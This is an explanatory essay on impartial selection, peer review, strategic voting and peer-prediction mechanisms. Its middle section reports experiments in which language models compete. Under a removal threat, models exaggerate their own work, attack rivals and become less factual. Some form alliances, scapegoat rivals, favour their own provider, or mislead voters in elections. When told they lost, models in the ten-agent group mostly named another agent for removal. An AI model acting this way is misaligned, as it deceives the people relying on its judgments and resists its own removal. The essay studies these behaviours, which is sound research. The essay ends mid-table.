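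Impartiality also doesn't prevent favoritism. A scientist who can't affect their own chances can still vote for a friend or a former student. Because votes don't affect the voter's own chances, voters have no selfish reason to lie, but they also have none to read the entries carefully. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) lists reduced effort by reviewers among the drawbacks of impartial rules. Fischer and Klimm suggest combining these rules with payments for informative reviews.

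Candidates can also tailor their work to please the voters. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* (2026) argues that academic review rewards researchers for following prevailing assumptions and may slow scientific progress. An impartial rule leaves this incentive in place because it limits only what candidates gain from the votes they cast.

### Do people downgrade their rivals?

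People mark down rivals when they benefit from it, though usually less than a purely selfish person would. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007), 160 students in groups of eight spent 30 minutes preparing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. Afterward, each student counted the others' envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same, and a US Postal Service letter carrier later assessed the work independently.

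All students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In some groups the most productive student also won $25. The supervisor alone chose the winner in half of these groups. In the other half, the choice of winner and everyone's pay depended on the average of the supervisor's and the students' assessments.

| | Envelopes per student | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by other students |
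|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Prize, supervisor decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Prize, students' assessments count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When there was no prize, students were slightly generous in counting one another's envelopes. When there was a prize and their assessments helped decide who won it, they credited one another with two fewer envelopes than the letter carrier did. They mainly undercounted those who had outproduced them, typically reporting a lead of four envelopes as three. The best strategy for winning was to report zero for everyone else, but students did this in only nine of about 280 counts.

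Some of the harshness wasn't strategic, since students also underrated one another by about one envelope when the supervisor alone chose the winner and they had nothing to gain from it. This difference was only marginally significant, but it suggests that impartial rules may not remove all the effects of rivalry on people's judgment.

The prize raised output when the supervisor chose the winner, but when students' assessments counted, output fell below its level without a prize. Carpenter and colleagues attribute the fall to students expecting unfair treatment. Only 60% of students in these groups expected others to report their work correctly, compared with 89% across the whole experiment, and the fall disappeared after accounting for this expectation. However, students were asked what they expected at the end of the session, so their answers may also reflect how they had just treated one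 another. The journal version, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), likewise concludes that a tournament increases effort only if office politics can't affect the result.

The size of the prize and how people think of their actions may also matter. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, another laboratory experiment, participants sabotaged one another more when the gap in pay was larger, and less when the experimenters called it "sabotage".

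*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) tested a setting closer to academic publishing. In each round, 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. Each participant anonymously scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10, and pictures with high scores went on display. In one version, every displayed picture earned a fixed reward. In the competitive version, the successful artists shared the reward, so an artist with a picture on display earned more if reviewers kept other pictures out.

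According to The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, many reviewers in the competitive version of the experiment deliberately lowered the scores of pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own, and agreement between reviewers fell. Competition also made the pictures more varied and innovative, but it didn't significantly raise their creativity, as judged by 620 outsiders who gave 23,627 ratings. Reviewers rejected more work under competition, but this didn't improve the average quality of what went on display, because they also rejected more good work.

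Balietti and colleagues suggest this could explain why some groundbreaking research ends up in less prestigious journals. Competition among reviewers may contribute, but the experiment can't show how much. Journal editors can overrule a reviewer, and even reviewers with no stake in the result may fail to recognize unusual work.

Behavior on a real website follows a similar pattern. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, analyzed 38 million ratings over ten years on Threadless, where members submit designs and rate one another's. Members often rated designs in weeks when they hadn't entered the contest, so the researchers could compare the same person's ratings with and without a stake in the result. They also used a change in the rating rules and another in the prizes to rule out other explanations.

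Less skilled members tended to overrate their own work, while more skilled members tended to mark down their closest rivals. The limits of the rating scale may explain the difference. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, and a strong design deserves 0.8 and a weak one 0.3. Rating one's own design at 1 adds 0.7 if it is weak but only 0.2 if it is strong. Giving a rival's design zero takes away 0.8 if it is strong but only 0.3 if it is weak. Marking down a rival also helps all the other contestants, so it is most attractive to someone with few other strong rivals.

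Skilled members were lenient toward people who didn't threaten their chances. Riedl and colleagues interpret this leniency as a sign of cooperation and suggest it may help members justify marking down their rivals. After others marked them down, weaker members were less likely to enter again, while stronger members were more likely to.

Stelmakh and colleagues studied which tactics people choose to manipulate a ranking. They had 55 Carnegie Mellon University students play a 20-player game in which each player had a different value from 1 to 20. Each student saw four other players' values and ranked those players, and the game combined everyone's rankings. The researchers told the students to improve their own position by ranking dishonestly. In the first four rounds, the other players were computer programs that ranked honestly.

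In the first round, half of the students whose tactics the researchers could classify reversed the true order, which on average gained them nothing. By the fourth round, 96% were putting their closest rivals last. A student with a value of 10 who saw players with values of 16, 12, 7 and 2 would rank them 2, 16, 7, 12. The player with 16 was too far ahead to catch, so ranking that player low would not have helped. In the fifth round the students played against one another, and 16% chose a tactic designed to exploit others who put their closest rivals last. The experiment shows that people can learn an effective way to manipulate rankings within a few rounds, but not how often they do so when nobody asks them to. Language models that vote on one another could use the same tactic.

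### Applicants who review applicants

Funders and observatories sometimes ask applicants to review one another because independent experts are scarce. Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari proposed such a scheme for allocating telescope time in 2009, and by 2013 the US National Science Foundation had adopted it for its Sensors and Sensing Systems program. Under the scheme, an applicant's chance of success depends partly on how closely their reviews match others of the same proposals.

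The scheme is deliberately not impartial. An applicant who unfairly marks down a strong rival will disagree with the other reviewers, which hurts the applicant's own proposal. But an applicant who spots a flaw that others will probably miss may also lose by reporting it. The scheme encourages reviewers to take care, but also to pander to what they expect other reviewers to think. Fischer and Klimm consider it debatable whether these incentives are right.

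The alternative is to divide the applicants into groups, have each group review another group's proposals, and fund a fixed number from each group. Applicants' reviews then can't affect their own chances of funding. Alon and colleagues suggest this for academic conferences, where authors often review other submissions.

Dividing applicants into groups loses some accuracy even if every review is honest and correct. Suppose a funder has 20 proposals and money for four, and randomly divides the applicants into two groups of ten with two grants each. The four best proposals split evenly between the groups only 42% of the time. If three are in the same group, one of them misses out. On average, the funder supports 3.3 of the best four, or 83%. With 200 proposals and 40 grants, the average rises to about 94%, because the best proposals usually split more evenly, in proportion, when there are more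 of them. Applicants also can't review proposals from their own group, so the person best qualified to judge a proposal may not be allowed to review it.

A rule that doesn't use chance has much weaker guarantees. Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg (2023), in *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights*, developed one that works with scores as well as votes. Each applicant competes in two groups and never meets the same rival twice, so a score that the rule must ignore in one group can count in the other. When the rule selects up to half of a large pool of applicants, it guarantees only about a quarter of the total score of the best possible selection, though the usual result may be far better.

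Whether an impartial rule is worth its drawbacks depends on how much people would manipulate a rule that isn't impartial. Stelmakh and colleagues note that conference reviewing and other important settings still use rules that aren't impartial, partly because impartial ones are harder to organize. They developed a statistical test for manipulation that checks whether reviewers' rankings help their own work more than chance would explain. If nobody is manipulating and works are assigned to reviewers at random, the test can be set to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

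When the researchers gave the test an honest ranking for comparison, it detected manipulation in 57% to 100% of trials using data from the first four rounds of their game. Without one, it detected manipulation in at most 17%. It also did poorly in the fifth round, which the researchers attribute to an unlucky assignment of players that made manipulation hard to detect. The test is therefore most useful when someone impartial can rank the same work. An instructor could grade one assignment personally, compare the results with the students' rankings, and decide whether later assignments need an impartial rule.

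## How do language models behave when other models choose among them?

People often give their rivals lower ratings when they stand to gain from it. Researchers have started to run similar contests in which language models argue, campaign and vote one another out. In most of these experiments, the prompt describes a prize or a punishment, but the outcome doesn't change the models that took part. The results therefore show how models respond to a description of competition. Training models on one another's choices could teach them to behave differently.

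### The threat of removal

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told models they were in a zero-sum discussion with only one winner. An agent could win only if an evaluator adopted its proposal, and the loser would be "removed from the platform". The prompt also told the agents to put the task first. In each round, every agent saw all the earlier proposals and wrote a new one. For comparison, the same models held ordinary debates without these rules.

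The main group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. They answered difficult search questions and wrote research proposals and short persuasive essays on social issues. Another model graded each text from 0 to 4 on flattery, inflammatory language, aggressiveness and puffery (inflated claims about one's own work). The over-competition score is the average of these four grades.

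For the search questions, the researchers measured the share of correct answers. For the other tasks, a model checked claims against search results and scored each 1 if true, 0.5 if partly true and 0 if false.

| Task | Condition | Over-competition | Accuracy or factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Ordinary debate | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| | Threat of removal | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| | Threat and a fair judge | 0.08 | 0.10 |
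| Research proposals | Ordinary debate | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| | Threat of removal | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| | Threat and a fair judge | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Ordinary debate | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| | Threat of removal | 1.18 | 0.26 |
| | Threat and a fair judge | 0.71 | 0.36 |

In the essays, the threat raised puffery from 0.50 to 1.80, inflammatory language from 0.24 to 1.62 and aggressiveness from 0.14 to 1.17. Flattery fell slightly, perhaps because this version had no judge. One agent dismissed its rivals' plans as "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric". Ma and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger on open-ended tasks because the agents had no correct answer to converge on.

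Some of this behavior may be less harmful than it looks from the scores. The grader's definition of aggressiveness includes presenting a rival's ideas as incomplete or inferior, and useful debate needs some of that criticism. The fall in factuality is more worrying, because tone alone can't explain it. The effect on search accuracy was much smaller, a fall from 24% to 20%.

Ma and colleagues also report that competition made debates drift away from their topic. The share of cases with a significant drift rose from 14.7% to 80.7% for the essays but fell from 25.4% to 17.5% for the research proposals.

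A larger group of ten agents also included GPT-5, GPT-4o and four other leading models of the time. Its over-competition scores were somewhat lower, at 0.92 for the essays and 0.89 for the proposals. But some of the added models, such as GPT-4o, competed less, and the researchers report no ten-agent debate without the threat. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of group size.

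The experiment also can't show how much the threat of removal mattered, because the same prompt introduced a single winner, an evaluator to convince and a punishment for losing. A version with a winner but no removal would help separate the effect of the threat from that of ordinary competition.

The models' own accounts also don't settle what the threat of removal meant to them, because their answers changed too much with the setting to be good evidence of a stable attitude toward losing. After each debate, the researchers told each model that it had lost and asked whether it accepted its removal. In groups of four, the models accepted at least 98% of the time. In the group of ten, the same four models instead named another agent as more deserving of removal at least 92% of the time.

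Developers could undo the effect of a prompt by changing the prompt, but they can't undo learned behavior this way. The models trained on simulated voters and shoppers, described earlier, produced more misrepresentation without being threatened. The Hunger Game models weren't trained on the outcome of their debates. They also date from 2025, and newer models may respond differently to the same threat.

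### Fair, biased and competing judges

The fair judge was a separate model that scored each proposal on task-related criteria and suggested improvements. It made the agents less competitive on every task. It also raised factuality in the essays and proposals, though not to the level of an ordinary debate.

The fair judge cut accuracy on the search questions from 20% to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that its feedback made the agents agree too soon and discouraged the guesses that a difficult search requires. The judge's instructions may also have contributed, because they contained no answer key and told the judge to score how confident an answer seemed as well as how likely it was to be right. A confident wrong answer could have scored higher than a tentative correct one.

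A biased judge praised one agent regardless of what it wrote. This made the models use more flattery, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The models also became less aggressive and inflammatory, but o3 and Grok 4 made slightly more inflated claims. An evaluator can thus make a debate more polite by giving agents a reason to please it.

In the version with peer judges, the agents voted after each round on whose proposal was worst, and the agent with the most votes left the debate. Over-competition was 0.70 for the essays and 0.59 for the proposals, about the same as with the fair judge. Peer voting gave each agent a reason to remove strong rivals, but it may also have discouraged insults, since each agent needed the others not to vote against it.

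Ma and colleagues think the agents voted mainly on quality, because the results roughly matched the models' ranks on a public leaderboard. o3 won 57% of the essay debates and 52% of the proposal debates, while Claude Opus 4 was the first to leave in every proposal debate. It was also the most inflammatory debater under the threat, so the others may have been voting against its tone as well as its ideas.

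The agents' explanations of their votes became more strategic over time. The grader's average score for scapegoating, which here means voting against another agent to protect oneself, rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third for the essays, and from 0.04 to 0.48 for the proposals. The score for expressing a desire to win rose from less than 0.1 to 0.80 for the essays and 0.97 for the proposals.

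These scores are low on a scale that runs to 4, and the rules may explain part of the increase. One member is removed per round, so a group of four has only two left by the third round. Each can then vote only against the other, whatever it thinks of the proposal. The grader could also miss strategic votes if the agents gave respectable reasons for them.

### Asking eliminated players for their votes

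Agent Island, the *Survivor*-style game from the first section, gives players a reason to restrain themselves, because eliminated players choose the winner. Random labels hide which model each player is. In each round, every player picks another for a private conversation, all players make a public pitch to stay, and each then votes in secret and explains its choice. Murphy notes that aggressive play may help a player survive for a while but risks losing the votes it needs to win.

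Alliances can shape votes that players justify on other grounds. In one logged game, players labeled XTFR and ZJLW agreed in the first round not to vote against each other. In the third round, a third player, QSZX, accused XTFR and a fourth, PXBB, of coordinating, citing nearly identical phrases in their pitches. XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW then voted to remove QSZX. All three gave similar reasons, saying that QSZX was talking about alliances instead of offering a clear standard for judging players.

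QSZX's ally, FDDZ, reasoned more explicitly about which removal would most damage the opposing group, and voted against ZJLW. Two rounds later XTFR also voted against ZJLW, despite their pact, and then lost the final to PXBB.

The reasons XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW gave don't show whether they were protecting their alliance or sincerely disliked the pitch. We know FDDZ voted strategically only because the log includes its calculations. One game also can't show how often models vote this way, but the logs of all 999 games are public, so other researchers could count.

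Murphy ranks the 49 models with a Bayesian version of the Plackett–Luce model described in the first section. Every model starts with an expected skill of 1. Winning a game raises the estimate, and winning against stronger players raises it more. The ranking is based only on who won each game, so a player that loses the final gets no more credit than one eliminated in the first round.

GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, whereas each of seven equal players would be expected to win 14%. Its estimated skill was 5.64, with a 95% range of 3.73 to 7.97. The estimates are much less certain for models that played rarely. One model that lost its only game had an estimated skill of 0.89, with a range of 0.02 to 3.35.

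The ranking measures success at being chosen by this group of models. No pitch has a correct answer, so a high rank doesn't show that a model is more accurate or honest than its rivals. The models also received no reward for winning, and Murphy warns that they might play differently if something real were at stake.

### Favoring one's own kind

In the final vote, models favored finalists from their own company by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). Murphy looked only at finals between models from different companies and adjusted for how popular each company's finalists were overall.

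| Provider | Extra support from its own models | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | Yes |
| Google | 10.4 points | No |
| xAI | 7.5 points | No |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | No |

Only the OpenAI estimate is clearly different from zero. The Google and xAI estimates are fairly large but uncertain, so they are weak evidence that those companies' models favor one another.

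A preference of this size can change which model wins. Suppose each of five voters is equally likely to choose either finalist. If two of them become 15.7 percentage points more likely to choose one finalist, that finalist's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 62%. A company with many models in the pool will more often have voters that favor its models, so the ranking may place them somewhat too high.

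Visible labels can produce much stronger divisions. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents had to agree on a leader or on which members to remove. The agents came from up to five families of open models and shared one goal. No agent gained by supporting its own family or lost anything by being removed.

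In some groups, each agent could see which family it and the others belonged to. In other groups this information was hidden, and in a third set the agents were given false family names. The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that tended to adopt one another's votes, and scored how closely these clusters matched the families, from 0 for no more overlap than chance would produce to 1 for a perfect match.

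| What the agents could see | Score when choosing a leader | Score when removing members |
|---|---|---|
| No family names | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False family names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

When the agents had false names, their clusters matched those names much better than they matched the actual models. The agents still grouped by name when the names were replaced with colors, such as teal and coral, so the reputations of particular companies or models can't explain the effect.

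The divisions made the groups slower and less successful. Agents that could see family names took about 30% more rounds and produced 55% more tokens, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. When groups chose a leader to answer difficult science questions, visible names reduced the rate of correct answers by about a tenth. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding family names from the agents but keeping them available to the program that coordinates the agents.

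This makes Murphy's result harder to explain, since Agent Island also hid the models' identities. Models may slightly prefer a familiar style. Del Giudice and colleagues found that models assigned a little more probability to messages written by their own family, even without labels. Such a preference could shift some votes in a final without splitting a group into factions. The two experiments also used different models, and Agent Island included many of the larger commercial ones.

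### Can models vote strategically?

A model may sincerely prefer its own provider's finalist, so favoring that finalist isn't necessarily strategic. A vote is strategic if the voter casts a dishonest ballot because it expects a better result than an honest one would bring. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under any voting rule that doesn't involve chance, a voter can sometimes get a better result by voting dishonestly if at least three options can win and no single voter always decides the outcome.

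Suppose five voters each name one option, and C wins any tie. Two voters choose B and two choose C. The fifth prefers A to B and B to C. An honest vote for A leaves B and C tied, so C wins. If the fifth voter chooses B instead, B wins, and they get their second choice rather than their last.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five options, covering five voting rules. A program tries every ballot the language model could cast to determine whether dishonesty would help and which ballot would help most, so no grader has to interpret the model's explanation.

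In half of the elections, no dishonest ballot would help, so a model that votes dishonestly in them is making a mistake. A random ballot improves the result in 22% of the elections where improvement is possible, but it is dishonest in 93% of those where dishonesty can't help. A strategic model should do much better on both measures.

The test also varies the instructions. In one version the model is told to vote honestly, and in another to get the best possible winner. In a third it is reminded that honest voting is important, and in a fourth it is told that it is an expert on voting. Comparing these versions would help separate a model's ability to vote strategically from its tendency to do so unprompted. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report results only for the baselines, not for language models.

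Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained other neural networks, more than 100,000 of them, to manipulate elections under eight voting methods. Learning to manipulate the Borda count, which gives options points according to their rank, was relatively easy. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, was harder. Random ballots show the opposite pattern in the newer benchmark, succeeding 30% of the time under instant-runoff voting and 13% under the Borda count. A voting rule may therefore be hard to manipulate deliberately even if random ballots often succeed.

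In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), ten open models, including Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1, proposed legal rules for situations such as a self-driving car collision. Each model then voted for one proposal, which could be its own. The model whose proposal won received 10 points, and every model received 5 in a tie.

If every agent votes for itself, they all tie and get 5 points. If just one agent votes for another instead, the other agent wins and the voter gets nothing, so voting for oneself is an equilibrium. But in groups of ten different models, no model voted for itself in more than 44% of rounds. In groups of five copies of the same model, the rate varied widely and reached 87% for Llama 2. The points in the prompt evidently weren't enough to make most models vote selfishly in mixed groups.

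Hota and Jokinen also measured how often an agent voted for another agent that had supported it in the previous round. This happened 16% of the time in mixed groups and 45% in groups of identical models. The difference partly reflects group size, since an agent voting at random would return a given vote 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% in a group of five.

The remaining difference could come from trading favors, but copies of the same model may just like the same proposals. Researchers could test this by hiding who had voted for whom, which should make agents return fewer votes if they were trading favors. The evidence is also limited, with six runs of the mixed group for each legal situation and only one for each group of identical models.

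### Electing a leader

Voting among models can help a group if the voters benefit from choosing well. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande et al., 2026), groups of agents managed a shared resource, such as fish in a lake. Each agent's goal was a large harvest, but if the group took too much, the resource would run out and the simulation would end.

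Suppose the lake holds 100 fish, and whatever remains after the harvest doubles. If eight agents each take 6.25, they leave 50, and the population returns to 100. If they take more, the population starts to shrink. In the experiment, the resource grew by a random factor that averaged two, and the simulation lasted at most six cycles.

In the groups with elections, four of the eight agents were candidates and the other four voted. The researchers assigned each candidate a set of values. Altruistic candidates put the group first even when that left them worse off, and prosocial ones wanted the group to do well. Individualistic candidates looked after themselves, while competitive ones also wanted the others to get less. Before each harvest the candidates proposed policies, and the voters chose one.

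Across all simulations, groups with elections harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without a leader and lasted more than twice as long. They also harvested 16.7% more than groups with a fixed leader. The table shows the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived | Equality (1 is equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118.1 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
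| Elected, average of three sets of candidates | 178.6 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101.2 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165.1 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 181.9 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 220.6 | 5.8 | 0.97 |

Groups that elected a leader did better than the average group with a fixed leader, but not as well as those with a fixed prosocial leader. Elections therefore mainly protected groups from getting a bad leader. They would be most useful where nobody knows in advance which candidates are selfish.

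Losing candidates continued to harvest, which complicates the comparison. In groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate took an average of 11.5 units per cycle, almost twice the sustainable amount. This helps explain why groups with elections were less equal, and it may have hidden some of the benefit of choosing a good leader.

Voters usually favored altruistic and prosocial candidates, and competitive candidates often received no votes. But the candidates had no separate reward for winning office, and they proposed policies that largely reflected the values their instructions gave them. A selfish candidate that was trying to get elected could copy the prosocial candidate's policy and then, once elected, take as much as it wanted.

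Some results suggest that elections are less useful when agents can mislead one another. In a version of the study that allowed this, the average harvest among GPT-4o groups with mostly self-interested candidates fell from 170.7 to 121.9, close to the 117.5 of groups without a leader. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, individualistic candidates also became more competitive in elections in some of these conditions. The study used older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so newer models might be better at recognizing misleading promises.

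*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) simulated campaigns in which candidates competed for votes. Over several days, two candidates with opposing political views posted on a social network alongside sixteen voters. Another agent invented news, including a scandal about the leading candidate. Most of the models were small, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A grading model assigned more than 125,000 persuasion labels to about 43,000 messages, or nearly three per message. The most common were appeals to credibility, emotion and logic, followed by vagueness and distraction. Most messages received at least one label, but some of these techniques are compatible with honesty. As Bao points out, a model's high count mainly means that it posted a lot. The experiment didn't include a version without an election for comparison, so it can't show how much of this behavior came from seeking votes.

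The results, from only eleven simulations, are weak evidence of which model campaigns best. Gemini 2.5 Flash won all four of its races when the voters' backgrounds stayed the same, but when the backgrounds varied between simulations, it won two races, tied two and lost two.

In some simulations, voters began demanding that candidates put their promises in writing, and "no ink, no vote" became a slogan. But the platform allowed only short posts, replies and likes, so candidates could claim that signed documents existed and nobody could check.

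*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a game in which agents decide how many tokens to contribute and elect a manager every five rounds. Candidates give speeches and can offer voters private deals, while the current manager has to defend its record. The researchers also record how much each agent says it will contribute. If an agent promises 15 tokens and contributes 5, they can measure the broken promise directly, without asking another model to judge how deceptive the message sounds.

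## Can honest reports be rewarded when no one knows the truth?

Forecasting contests and audits of AI agents can reward accuracy because someone eventually finds out what was right. Nobody can check a restaurant review this way, so peer prediction compares people's reports with one another instead. The difficulty is doing this without rewarding people for saying what everyone else says.

### Why paying for agreement fails

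The simplest rule, output agreement, rewards two people if they give the same answer. The ESP Game, an online game in which two players try to give an image the same label, uses this rule.

Suppose 90% of restaurants are good, and a visitor's experience matches the restaurant's true quality 80% of the time. Visitors then have a good meal 74% of the time. One who has a bad meal should still believe that the restaurant is good with probability

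0.9 × 0.2 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

and that another visitor will have a good meal with probability

0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2 ≈ 0.62.

If the other visitor reports honestly, saying "good" produces agreement 62% of the time and saying "bad" only 38%. The visitor therefore does better by saying "good" despite the bad meal. If everyone reasons this way, everyone reports "good" and readers learn nothing.

The strong prior belief causes the problem. If only half of restaurants were good, a visitor who had a bad meal would see a 0.68 probability that another visitor had one too, so an honest report would earn a higher expected reward than a false one.

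### Scoring the forecast behind a report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; journal version 2005) proposed the fix that gave peer prediction its name. A visitor still reports only "good" or "bad". The website uses that report to forecast another visitor's report, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

In the example, a report of "good" implies a 78% chance that the other visitor will say "good", and a report of "bad" implies a 62% chance. With the Brier score, where lower is better, a visitor who had a bad meal has an expected loss of

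reporting "bad": 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 0.237

reporting "good": 0.237 + (0.78 − 0.62)² ≈ 0.265

using unrounded probabilities. After a good meal, the expected loss is 0.169 for "good" and 0.198 for "bad". Honesty is therefore the best reply to honesty. A visitor can report a bad meal and expect the other visitor to disagree, because the website has already allowed for that. Visitors don't have to do the arithmetic, but they do have to trust the website to get it right.

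The incentive to visit the restaurant is small. Someone who never goes and says "good" has an expected loss of 0.194, compared with 0.187 for someone who eats there and reports honestly. If eating there and writing the review costs a visitor the equivalent of $1 in effort, each point of the score would have to be worth about $136 to make the effort worthwhile. Miller and colleagues show that raising all the payments in proportion strengthens the reward for effort without changing which report is best. With at least three raters, the website can balance its budget by funding each rater's payment from another's.

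The website also needs to know how common good restaurants are and how reliable visitors' experiences are, and visitors have to agree with its figures. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these figures from past ratings. If visitors may disagree with the figures, the website can ask for their beliefs separately, preferably before they try the restaurant.

Finally, each person's signal must carry information about other people's signals. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for research in economic theory, describes a scheme that did not meet this condition. The scheme, from one of the AI research methods the paper compares, was meant to reward honest grading, but it scored each grade against a quantity that was independent of what the grader had seen. A grader could therefore do at least as well by always giving the same grade, and the method's internal reviewer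 rejected the scheme.

### Asking people what others will say

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which doesn't require the designer to know the prior. It asks respondents for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

log(actual share who gave it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Respondents also earn a separate score for accurate predictions. The first score rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", which may still be minority answers.

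In the restaurant example, visitors who had a good meal predict that 22% of people will say "bad", and those who had a bad meal predict 38%. If the restaurant is bad, 80% will say "bad", far more than the average prediction of 34%. If it is good, 20% will say "bad", slightly below the average prediction of 24%. Someone who had a bad meal thinks there is a 31% chance that the restaurant is bad, and so expects to score 0.13 by saying "bad" and −0.31 by saying "good". Someone who had a good meal expects to score 0.04 by saying "good" and −0.17 by saying "bad".

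According to MIT, where Prelec works, projects have applied the method to judgments of art, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasting. Its main drawbacks are that it adds a question and needs many respondents. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) notes that its guarantee of honesty strictly requires infinitely many. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes designed a version for small groups in 2012, but its participants can earn the maximum reward by all giving the same answer.

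### Comparing agreement across tasks

If people answer several similar questions, the designer can measure how often their answers would agree by chance. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes a mechanism that pays two people for agreeing on the same task, minus the rate at which their answers agree on different tasks.

Suppose two critics each review several restaurants. If both always say "good", their reviews always match, whether they are of the same restaurant or different ones, so each critic earns 1 − 1 = 0. If both are honest, their reviews match 68% of the time for the same restaurant and 61.5% of the time for different ones, so each critic earns an average of 0.065 per review.

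After a bad meal, a critic who says "bad" will match the other critic's review of the same restaurant 38% of the time and a review of a different restaurant 26% of the time. If each review counts once in each comparison, saying "bad" earns about 0.12 and saying "good" loses the same amount. The critic does better by reporting the bad meal honestly because the reward depends on the difference between the two match rates.

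Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. One other equilibrium, in which everybody reports the opposite of what they saw, pays the same. Their rule works without the prior, but it allows only two possible answers and assumes that people who make an effort are right more often than not.

When a question has more than two possible answers, some disagreements are also informative. Suppose students grade essays, and 30% of grades are low, 30% are middle and 40% are high. A student who thinks an essay deserves a middle grade expects another student to grade it middle with probability 0.34 and high with probability 0.48. Under the simple rule, reporting "middle" scores 0.34 − 0.30 = 0.04 on average and reporting "high" scores 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08, so the student inflates the grade.

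In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) found that peer grades on a large online course platform don't meet the condition that guarantees honesty under the simple rule. Their alternative, correlated agreement, counts two answers as a match if they occur together more often than by chance. A middle grade and a high grade now match, so "middle" earns 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12, and no other grade earns more.

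However, if high grades also match both middle and high ones, "high" earns 0.12 too. The student no longer gains by inflating the grade, but has no reason to be precise either. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states the condition for honesty to be strictly best, which is that no two answers match exactly the same set of other answers.

| Rule | What people report | What the designer must know | What else it requires |
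|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Their answer | Nothing | An answer that makes the same answer from a peer the most likely one |
| Original peer prediction | Their answer | The prior and how reliable signals are | Agreement with the designer's figures |
| Bayesian truth serum | Their answer and a prediction of others' | Nothing about the prior | Many respondents who share a prior |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | Answers to several tasks | That effort makes people right more often than not | Similar, independent tasks with two answers |
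| Correlated agreement | Answers to several tasks | Which pairs of answers tend to occur together | Similar, independent tasks |

Correlated agreement can work with just two people and three tasks if the designer knows which answers tend to occur together. With many tasks, the designer can estimate this from the reports, though the guarantee of honesty is then approximate.

### When everyone gives the same answer

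Under the original method, people can do better by ignoring their signals. If every visitor in the restaurant example says "good", each has a loss of 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 when everyone is honest. A visitor who alone says "bad" has a loss of 0.148, so nobody gains by deviating. Everyone saying "bad" is also an equilibrium, but with a much higher loss of 0.379.

Changing the payments can't always make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings showed in 2005 that with two people, two possible answers and one task, any such payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

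With four or more people, a designer can pay the most for agreeing with a majority that isn't unanimous. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* modifies the original method so that the honest equilibrium pays strictly more than any other. But according to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), the designer still has to know the full prior. Under multi-task rules, the uninformative equilibria still exist but pay nothing.

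Whether this problem matters depends on which equilibrium people find. Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this question in *Trick or Treat* (2014), with 1,988 online workers playing 861 games. In each round, the players received candy from one of two houses. One house gave M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70% of the time, and both gave gummy bears otherwise. Each player saw only their own candy, then reported its kind to a clown. In four versions of the game, the clown paid players by comparing their reports. In the fifth, each person played alone for a fixed payment.

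| Payment | If all are honest | If all say the same thing | Games that settled on one shared answer | Games that settled on honesty |
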